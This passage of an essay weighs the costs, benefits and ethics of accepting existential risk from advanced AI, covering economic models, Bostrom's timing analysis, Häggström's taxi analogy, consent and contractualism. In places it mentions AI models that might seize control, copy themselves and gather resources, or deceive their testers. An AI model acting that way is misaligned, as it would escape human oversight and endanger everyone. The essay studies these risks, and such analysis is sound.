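| γ | Consumption grows by 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth of 10%, and lives twice as long |
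|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds so little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6 on the model's scale, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway. With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

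Longer lives matter more than higher incomes because the ceiling on the value of extra income does not apply to them. In the model, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% risk. The strongest economic case for accepting danger from AI is therefore that it could improve medicine and help people live longer. Someone who expects AI to make people rich without lengthening their lives should accept a risk of only a few per cent.

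But the 29% limit comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, and it assumes that nothing else will ever reduce mortality as much. Jones leaves delay out of his model, though he notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Under the same assumptions that produce the 29% limit, with γ at 2 and lives twice as long, his equations imply that a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk to about 9.1%. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing is best in some cases.

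### What safety is worth

In a companion paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much to pay to make it safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. This is less surprising when compared with Covid-19, since Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened.

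How much to spend on safety also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures leave out future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the main result to 29.5%.

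A slowdown can be assessed using the same value per life as other safety measures. Suppose it cost each American 1% of GDP per head each year for ten years, or about $8,500 in total. At $10 million per life, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.085 percentage points. That threshold is low, but a slowdown could cost far more than 1% if AI would otherwise make the economy grow by 10% a year. Agencies also base the $10 million figure on how much money people accept or give up for small changes in their own risk, so it may be a poor guide to what people would pay to prevent everyone's death at once.

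### Gradual adoption

Jones leaves out what people might learn while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) centre their model on this learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applying the logic of option value to a whole economy. A planner decides when each sector should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. They assume a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each sector using the technology at that point has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage worth between one and five times its output.

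On these figures, the chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. The planner should therefore let the sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first, and add the more dangerous ones as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

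A technology that improves faster thus calls for slower adoption, which seems backwards. One reason is that people can do more harm with a more capable tool. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, most of the value lies in the distant future, so losing a few early years of benefits matters little. This holds only if the possible damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

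Unregulated companies would adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They might even adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. Barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date is simpler, and can work better than no regulation. Jones also thinks that AI companies impose large risks on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

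The figures of 40 and 60 years are not predictions, and the model behind them assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. If they learn mainly through use, some early adoption is worthwhile, which is why Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. A restriction can also do harm beyond the delay it causes. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to widen product liability.

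A more serious problem is that the model treats the danger as coming from a single technology. AI companies replace their systems every few months, so a year without disaster from the old ones gives less reassurance about their replacements. The model also assumes that society survives the disaster and can stop using the technology wherever its adoption is reversible. These assumptions fit cyberattacks and disinformation better than extinction. The model offers guidance on where people should use AI, but little on whether companies should train more capable systems.

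### Two answers from Nick Bostrom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published two calculations that support opposite conclusions. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counts everyone who could ever live. Advanced technology could one day support an enormous population across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a huge number of possible lives. Bostrom still concludes that making technology as safe as possible matters more than developing it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a negligible share of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

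Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and around 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Building it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

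His model of delay is the second formula above with *V*₀ = 40, *V*₁ = 1,400 and a discount rate of 2.5%, which is the rate at which people die while they wait. To break even, a two-year delay must lower a 10% risk to about 5.5%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for many other cases. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is eight months when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 2.6 years when it removes half. At an initial risk of 1%, waiting is rarely best. Even this calculation, which is about as favourable to speed as any in the literature, supports a delay when the risk is substantial and safety work is productive.

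Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk from 10% to 5%. People now alive would lose by waiting, since their life expectancy would be about 1,045 years instead of 1,260. If everyone who might live over the next billion years counts equally, ten years is almost nothing and the delay is clearly right. The two calculations can use the same facts about AI and still reach opposite conclusions, because they differ on whose lives count.

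The result also depends on the assumption that success would extend lives by 1,400 years. If it extended them by only 20, a two-year delay would only need to lower a 10% risk to about 8.8% to be worthwhile, even counting only people now alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work rather than claiming that only present people matter, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

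In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom replies that an author is still responsible for choosing which half of the question to publish first. He also argues that the calculation misrepresents the people it does count, since most of them would refuse to accept a large risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life, and many care what happens after they die. This is a strong objection to using life expectancy in a cost-benefit analysis, because economists normally measure benefits by what people would give up to get them. If people would accept shorter lives so that their grandchildren can live, that preference belongs in the calculation even if only the living count, though including it still would not replace their consent.

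Few voters would accept the ruinous sacrifices that the 2003 argument could justify to lower the risk of extinction by a tiny amount. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on that argument. They argue that governments do not need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, a claim that Jones's figures support.

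Even someone who cares only about the very long run should not wait forever to deploy AI, because other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the danger of deploying AI. If everything else carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting helps as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

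### Why the discount rate is so contested

At a discount rate of 2%, a benefit 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. Discounting at that rate removes almost all the value of Bostrom's billion years. The choice of discount rate, which looks technical, can therefore determine whether future generations matter at all in the analysis.

Economists discount future money partly because later generations will probably be richer and get less from each extra dollar. That is a good reason to discount future income, but it does not make a future death less bad. Another reason is that people may not survive to enjoy the benefit, which justifies a discount rate as high as that risk. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about well-being simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this when the well-being belongs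 to other people.

A lower discount rate can favour either caution or speed, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In Jones's model, if AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90% when the future is barely discounted, because so many later people would enjoy longer lives. This result depends on the assumption that society must build AI now or do without its medicine forever. If society could have the same medicine after a 20-year delay, the loss from waiting would be small at a low discount rate.

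Bostrom also gets mixed results from discounting. When AI only lengthens life, discounting favours a later launch, because the added centuries are far in the future. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If AI would also make life much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

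### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Jones calls the yearly risks in his first model "completely made up", and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their parameters. Critics may reasonably ask what a formula adds if its inputs are guesses.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, answers that policymakers cannot avoid such guesses. A pedestrian can decline to state the chance of being hit by a car, but must still cross the road or stay on the kerb. He also refers to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does not, will lose 20 cents whatever happens. Avoiding such losses requires holding probabilities that add up to one.

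Consistent probabilities can still lack any basis in evidence, which was Sunstein's point about his Labradors. The formulas are therefore most useful for the break-even analysis he recommends. If a two-year delay is worthwhile whenever it removes at least one percentage point of risk, supporters and opponents can argue about whether it would remove that much. That question is easier to study than the total risk, though still hard.

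### Fat tails and tiny chances

A further problem arises when the worst outcomes contribute most to the expected loss. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, a 1% chance of causing $10 billion, a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion, and so on. Each outcome adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing for as long as the list continues. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in damage, later outcomes would soon add little to the total.

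In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that limited data can give people's estimates a fat tail even if the true distribution has a thin one. They do not know how widely the true distribution spreads, and allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in their estimates. When he added the standard assumption that losses become unboundedly bad as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss was infinite, which implied that society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

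Extinction puts an upper limit on what people now alive can lose from AI, so the break-even formula still gives a finite answer. Weitzman's argument is still a reason to include unlikely outcomes in the calculation. An agency that estimated the ordinary harms of AI, such as fraud and lost jobs, but left out a small chance of extinction could miss most of the expected loss. Phillips-Robins reports that some of the climate models used by the American government had the same flaw because they left out extreme warming.

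If future people count too, the possible loss becomes so large that almost any chance of it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However little you trust the stranger, some promised reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

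Such reasoning is harder to reject than it looks. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a person who is certain of some good outcome. The person can trade it for a 99.9% chance of something ten times better, and can keep making trades that each reduce the chance by 0.1% of its current value and make the outcome ten times better. Each trade looks sensible. After 10,000 of them, the person has about a one in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably good outcome and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, the person must either refuse one of the trades, giving up an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, or deny that a series of improvements ends in something better than its start.

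Current estimates of the danger from AI are much larger than these tiny chances. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above the level at which people ignore a fatal risk, and no regulator would let an airline lose one flight in 260. Pascalian reasoning can also favour building AI recklessly, as in Jones's result that infinite consumption would justify almost any risk of extinction. Assuming a ceiling on well-being blocks that result, and it is also one way to refuse Beckstead and Thomas's trades. Someone who relies on the ceiling to reject reckless acceleration cannot consistently drop it when vast numbers favour caution.

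### Official rules for catastrophic risk

American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major new rules under guidance called Circular A-4. When Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022, no public assessment of a regulation had included an estimate of the value of preventing misaligned AI. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies to treat some small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

He proposed that the circular should tell agencies to estimate catastrophic risks in numbers, so that they wouldn't ignore a risk merely because it was improbable. Agencies would also have to give a careful explanation in words, so that they wouldn't rely on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. He also proposed that each relevant agency should report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field and suggest ways to reduce them. He preferred this to adopting the precautionary principle, partly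 because cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched in Washington that trying to replace it would probably fail.

The government revised the circular in November 2023 and lowered its standard discount rate to 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version, with rates of 3% and 7%, though agencies may also test a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. At the 7% rate, a two-year delay would be justified only if it lowered a 10% risk of extinction to 6.5%, compared with 9.0% under the 2023 version. An official who also forgot to count interim benefits would conclude that no reduction in risk could justify the wait. Better guidance would help, but it applies only to rules that agencies write, so it does not oblige Congress or an AI company to do this kind of analysis.

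### Where cost-benefit analysis and precaution agree

Suppose again that the future is worth 100 without advanced AI and 150 with it, that the discount rate is 2%, and that a two-year delay would halve the risk, whatever its size. Waiting then lowers the expected value by about 1.7 units if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, but raises it by about 13.6 if Hinton's 20% is right. Someone who gives Hinton's figure an 11% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the superforecasters, should wait. This conclusion doesn't depend on maximin or risk aversion. A precautionary rule of acting on credible but unproved danger would lead to the same decision.

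They also agree about some excessive precautions. On either estimate, a 30-year halt that merely halved the risk would be worse than going ahead, though only slightly worse on Hinton's. Steel's efficiency requirement would also rule it out, because the two-year delay would provide the same safety while sacrificing much less.

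## Imposing a risk compared with withholding a benefit

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who causes or bears them. Many critics of the AI companies think it therefore misses the main objection, that a few companies expose everyone to a danger hardly anyone else agreed to. They consider it worse to risk killing people than to withhold a cure from them, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. But critics who make this argument often conflate four asymmetries, and AI development does not always involve all of them.

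### Four asymmetries

A limited gain, such as a higher income, differs in size from a total loss. A driver alone on the road who risks death to arrive five minutes early misjudges the size of the stakes but wrongs nobody else. Timing is a separate difference, since a vaccine that comes two years late can still protect people, while the loss of a species is permanent.

Agency concerns who causes a loss. Pushing a stranger into a river is worse than walking past one who is already drowning, although the stranger loses just as much either way. Distribution concerns who gains and who is harmed. If a factory owner takes the profit while the neighbours breathe the fumes, the neighbours have grounds for complaint even if the fumes only make them cough.

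A cure could give decades to a patient with a year to live, but one that arrives in two years would be too late. A government that forbids research is actively preventing a benefit rather than failing to provide it. The owners of an AI company would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Anyone who argues for restraint therefore has to show which asymmetry applies, and to whom.

### The taxi and the rising bridge

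In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The release would give millions of people a useful product, but with some risk that the model would seize control of the world and perhaps kill everyone.

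He thinks an unaligned machine of such power is possible, because evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. He considers it more debatable how soon people could build one.

Häggström admits that the taxi driver's case differs from Altman's in three ways. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for an AI model. The possible good and harm are both far greater with AI. The driver at least asks the passengers' permission. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

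Only the lack of permission clearly favours restraint. The unknown risk could as easily be well below 1% as above it, so not knowing the odds favours restraint only for someone who already thinks that ignorance calls for caution. The larger stakes could favour either side. A passenger with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1% chance of death to save five minutes loses 146 days of life on average. That is a terrible bet even for a selfish person, so rejecting it doesn't require a special principle about imposing risks.

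Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack, and that arriving five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. The jump would save 0.1 lives on average and cause about 0.04 deaths, counting the driver's. Many families would tell the driver to go. The benefits people expect from AI include some that would save lives and some that are only conveniences, like arriving five minutes sooner on an ordinary trip.

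Häggström's case also rests on how little the companies know. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed. It released the model anyway, much as the physicists went ahead with the Trinity test. Häggström adds that testing before release is largely circular, because testers can trust the results only if they already know the model is not deceiving them. They also have to run the model to test it, so they would be the first exposed to a dangerously persuasive one.

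He concludes that developers who cannot offer meaningful guarantees are acting impermissibly, and that competition explains their behaviour without excusing it. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several stronger models without a catastrophe, but this does not show that the risk was acceptable, because most reckless driving also ends without a crash.

### The Faust parameter

Häggström would accept a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a model ends civilisation, since he probably runs a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. If the chance were one in a million, the expected death toll from a release would be 8,000, which he takes very seriously but does not treat as decisive.

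His term for the highest acceptable risk comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

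Some readers mistook this figure for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was only the risk he would tolerate. He separately estimated the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction someone would accept from continued AI development. He does not reveal his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%.

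Like the fixed ceiling that Stefánsson criticised, this kind of limit fails if developers apply it separately to each release. If every release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. That chance falls from 50.3% after 34 releases to 49.3% after 35, making extinction more likely than survival.

| Risk per release | Survival after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
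|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81.7% | 49.3% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 70.3% | 36.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 90.5% |

In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released three leading models in about a month. At that rate, 35 releases would take about a year. To keep their combined risk at 2%, each release would have to carry a risk below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. No developer could keep the combined risk at 2% alone, because its rivals' releases add to it.

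The risks from successive releases may not be independent. If all the danger came from a single flaw that the first release would expose, later releases would add no risk, though more capable models could have new flaws. Aaronson's 2% was also the total risk he would accept for answers to humanity's greatest questions. A developer that takes a 2% risk to release a slightly better chatbot uses up that total while answering few of those questions.

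### Benefits that nobody asked for

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a reason to think that harms weigh more than benefits of the same size. As Singh reconstructs her principle in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, we may seriously harm people without their consent only to spare them a greater harm, not merely to make them better off. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of the water, but a doctor may not break a patient's arm to give him 20 extra IQ points, even though the patient could reasonably choose that exchange for himself.

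In Shiffrin's parable, a rich man drops cubes of gold from a plane onto an island whose people do not need money. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be better off overall, but the rich man still had no right to put him in danger.

Her distinction separates AI's benefits into two kinds. Extra wealth for people who are already comfortable is like the gold. A cure for cancer removes a harm, so it could justify imposing some risk, at least on people who would otherwise get cancer. Bostrom would extend this to everyone, because ageing kills anyone who doesn't die of something else first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone will also die if nobody does. His comparison with surgery rests on this reasoning.

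If ageing counts as a disease, building superintelligence to cure it might satisfy Shiffrin's principle. But surgeons presume consent only when they cannot ask the patient, and most of the people at risk from AI could be asked. A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, so others can wait for better methods, whereas nobody can opt out of an existential catastrophe.

Shiffrin's principle may be too strict. She was writing about having children, and Singh argues that the principle makes procreation generally wrong, because parents expose a child to serious harms for benefits the child never requested. Shiffrin does not go that far, but she does require parents to help with the burdens. Many people would rather give up the principle than accept Singh's conclusion.

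*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines a similar difficulty with rights against risk. If everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, even driving to work seems to violate it. One solution is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's right. Another is to let people infringe the right if they pay compensation. Singh doubts that paying afterwards can make a harmful act permissible, and after extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Anyone who asserts such a right against AI companies therefore needs a threshold, which again means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

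### Doing harm, allowing harm and stopping a rescue

Most people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A company whose model kills people has harmed them. If the company withholds the model, patients it might have helped are no worse off than if it had never built the model, and few people think a company owes strangers a cure it has not discovered. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore gives a company a strong reason for restraint when it decides about its own work.

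The distinction between causing harm and allowing it gives less support to a government ban. Holding back a swimmer who is on the way to a drowning child is much closer to killing than staying on the bank and allowing the death. If stronger AI would bring cures, a government that forbids it is holding back would-be rescuers. Aaronson points out that restricting a technology usually takes government force. He also argues that the campaigners who made nuclear power expensive, though sure that they were preventing harm, increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and helped to cause the climate crisis.

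The people who die during a delay also lose everything. For an 80-year-old woman with cancer, dying next year would be as complete a loss as dying in an AI catastrophe, though she may care a great deal whether her grandchildren survive her. Extinction is a greater loss because it also kills everyone else and prevents whatever they would have gone on to do.

A government may stop some rescues because they endanger other people. The police can pull over an ambulance that is speeding through a crowded market, although the patient inside may die. Whether they should depends on how likely the driver is to hit someone, how much the patient would gain from the speed, and whether there is a safer route. The danger from frontier AI is uncertain but could reach everyone. The benefit to patients is also uncertain, because the cures AI might help develop do not exist yet. The equivalent of a safer route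 is to slow development while doctors and researchers continue to use existing models. A government that does this can justify its decision to patients much better than one that permanently stops both development and use.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Suppose a release gives one investor a benefit worth 50 and nine other people a benefit worth 1 each, while exposing all ten to a risk that each would count as a harm of 3. The benefits total 59 and the harms 30, so the release passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But for nine of the ten people, the risk outweighs the benefit. Research ethics committees often require that a clinical trial's benefits to each participant outweigh the risks to that participant, a stricter standard that this release would fail.

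The investor could solve the problem by paying 3 to each of the others, which would leave all ten better off. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a similar condition. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. AI companies could move towards such a system by sharing their profits or providing medical advances cheaply. This would not satisfy people who would refuse the risk at any price.

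Fairness can also be a reason to move faster. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal delay, because people with the worst prospects have the most to gain from early success. A healthy investor might be able to wait ten years for new medicine that a poor and seriously ill person needs now.

### What could count as consent

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that if consent means the actual agreement of each person, requiring it gives every member of society a veto over anything that exposes them to risk. One objector could prevent a railway, a power station or a vaccination programme. If AI companies needed such consent from everyone they put at risk, as doctors need informed consent from a patient, one person could veto AI development. But a dying patient could presumably veto a slowdown too, which would leave no permissible policy.

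Hansson concludes that informed consent is the wrong idea for decisions about large groups, because individuals without a veto cannot opt out. He also objects that asking for consent presents people with a finished proposal, when they ought to help develop the alternatives. A vote on whether OpenAI may release its next model would have this fault. People would have more influence through a public decision about which dangers should trigger a halt, or how fast governments should raise a cap on computing power.

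Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. Instead he wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later reply to Bostrom, he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold such a vote today. An American election would cover only about 4% of the people at risk, so an agreement among many governments is probably the closest substitute.

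Even a majority of the world's people might not have the authority to accept an existential risk for everyone else. Minorities accept defeat in elections partly because they can try to reverse the result at the next one, which extinction would make impossible. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority, or to let a majority accept only small risks.

Aaronson raises a fair objection to asking AI companies to get consent. He notes that nobody authorised the inventors of the printing press, electric power or the car, and he asks what right anyone would have to take AI away from people who want it. But people could usually correct what went wrong with those inventions, and their makers did not warn that they might kill everyone.

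### What the polls show

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed from 24 to 28 September thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

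These answers make it hard to claim that Americans have tacitly consented to the current pace, but they do not show why people object to it. Protecting workers ranked about as high as human control, and a truck driver from Minnesota told the interviewer that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. Someone who wants slower development for that reason has not expressed a view about extinction. The survey also had no question about how long people would wait for new medicines in return for a given reduction in risk.

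In a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults taken about a week earlier, people generally wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important, so the wording of the question may matter a good deal.

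People can consistently want both a slower pace and a lead over China if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States could slow down and stay ahead. The polls do not show which they would give up if they had to choose. They give a politician good grounds to propose a slowdown, but not to claim a mandate for a ban. They also leave out people outside the United States, who make up more than nine-tenths of humanity.

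### A small risk to everyone

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, seems well suited to protecting people from risks that others impose. Its supporters hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individual complaints one at a time, so many small complaints cannot together outweigh a large one.

Contractualists disagree about when to assess a complaint that involves risk. On the ex ante view, each person's claim depends on how good or bad a policy looks for them beforehand. Rüger describes and rejects this view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. On the ex post view, claims depend on what actually happens to people, even if nobody can tell in advance who will be affected.

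*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case in which somebody must release a hazardous substance over either Florida or California. If it goes to Florida, a man named Bob will lose his leg. If it goes to California, 40 million people will each face a one in 40 million risk of death. Suppose that exactly one of them will die. On the ex ante view, Bob's certain loss gives him a stronger complaint than so small a risk gives any Californian, so the substance should go to California, even though someone there will die. On the ex post view, it should go to Florida, because death is worse than losing a leg.

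*Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* supports the ex post answer with the example of a gunman who has vowed to kill one random person in London. The risk to each Londoner is one in several million, but the police should obviously stop him.

AI could impose a small risk on people individually or all together. Faulty medical advice might give each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, or there might be a one-in-a-million chance that a model kills everyone at once.

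| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | One in a million | One in a million |
| Average number of deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost certain | One in a million |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | A millionth of a death | A millionth of a death |
| Strongest ex post complaint | A whole death | A death, discounted to a millionth |

The ex ante view treats the separate risks and the risk of extinction alike, and a modest benefit to each person could justify either. Supporters of the ex post view object strongly to the separate risks, because thousands of people will almost certainly die. But if they give a complaint less weight the less likely it is that anybody will have it, they must object much less to the risk of extinction. If they give every complaint full weight, however unlikely, they will have trouble permitting anything that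 might kill someone. Neither view gives extra weight to the fact that extinction would kill eight billion people instead of one.

A slowdown makes this problem worse for supporters of restraint. If it delays a cure, some patients will almost certainly die because of the delay, and on the ex post view each of them has a complaint of nearly full strength. The ex ante view can also favour speed, since a patient whose chance of survival would rise by ten percentage points with faster development may have a stronger claim than a healthy person facing a 2% risk of extinction. Contractualists could reply that a complaint about being killed outweighs one about not being saved, but their argument would then depend mostly on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

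Some philosophers combine the two views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. This approach fits AI better, because living for years under a threat of extinction is a burden even if the threat never materialises. Steuwer would discount complaints only for objective risk, not for risk that merely reflects our ignorance. A finished model may already have whatever dispositions would make it dangerous, and the developer's "2%" estimate may express only uncertainty about them. If so, Steuwer's view arguably gives people a much stronger complaint than the figure suggests. But to explain why extinction is worse than a single death, contractualists still have to let the number of victims count.

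### People who do not exist yet

Counting future people seems to make the case for restraint overwhelming. Häggström notes that a one in a million risk means an average loss of 8,000 lives if we count the eight billion people alive now, but 10 billion if we use Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10 million billion possible future people. Counting future people also strengthens the asymmetry of timing, because someone born after a slowdown ends loses little or nothing from it.

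It is less clear that preventing future people from existing wrongs them. If humanity dies out, they will never be born, so none of them will have a complaint. If humanity instead survives under a permanent AI dictatorship, its later subjects would probably not have existed under a different policy, because large social changes affect who meets whom and which children they have. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* observes that it affects a disturbingly large share of choices about the future.

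Many philosophers reply that a future full of good lives is valuable even if its absence wrongs nobody. Anyone who accepts this has a much stronger reason to avoid extinction. But that reason concerns how good the world will be, not what a company owes the people it endangers, and opponents can reject it without contradicting themselves.

Häggström has some sympathy for arguments about the far future, but now considers them an impractical detour when AI might, by 2030, kill people who are already alive. A 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths among them, including children who would lose nearly their whole lives and cannot vote on the matter.

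## "If we do not build it, someone else will"

A company might agree that it would be wrong to expose eight billion people to a 2% risk of extinction, and still deny that it is doing so. It might argue that people will face the danger whatever it decides, because a rival would build the same system a few months later. This is the replacement argument for why a developer may go ahead. Häggström thinks it partly explains why company leaders who warn of extinction keep building, and cites Sam Altman's remark from 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei also says others will go ahead regardless.

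### The argument and its two versions

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. If our company does not build this system, another company will.
2. The outcome will be no worse if we build it than if the other company does.
3. An act that makes the outcome no worse than it would otherwise have been is permissible.
4. So we may build it.

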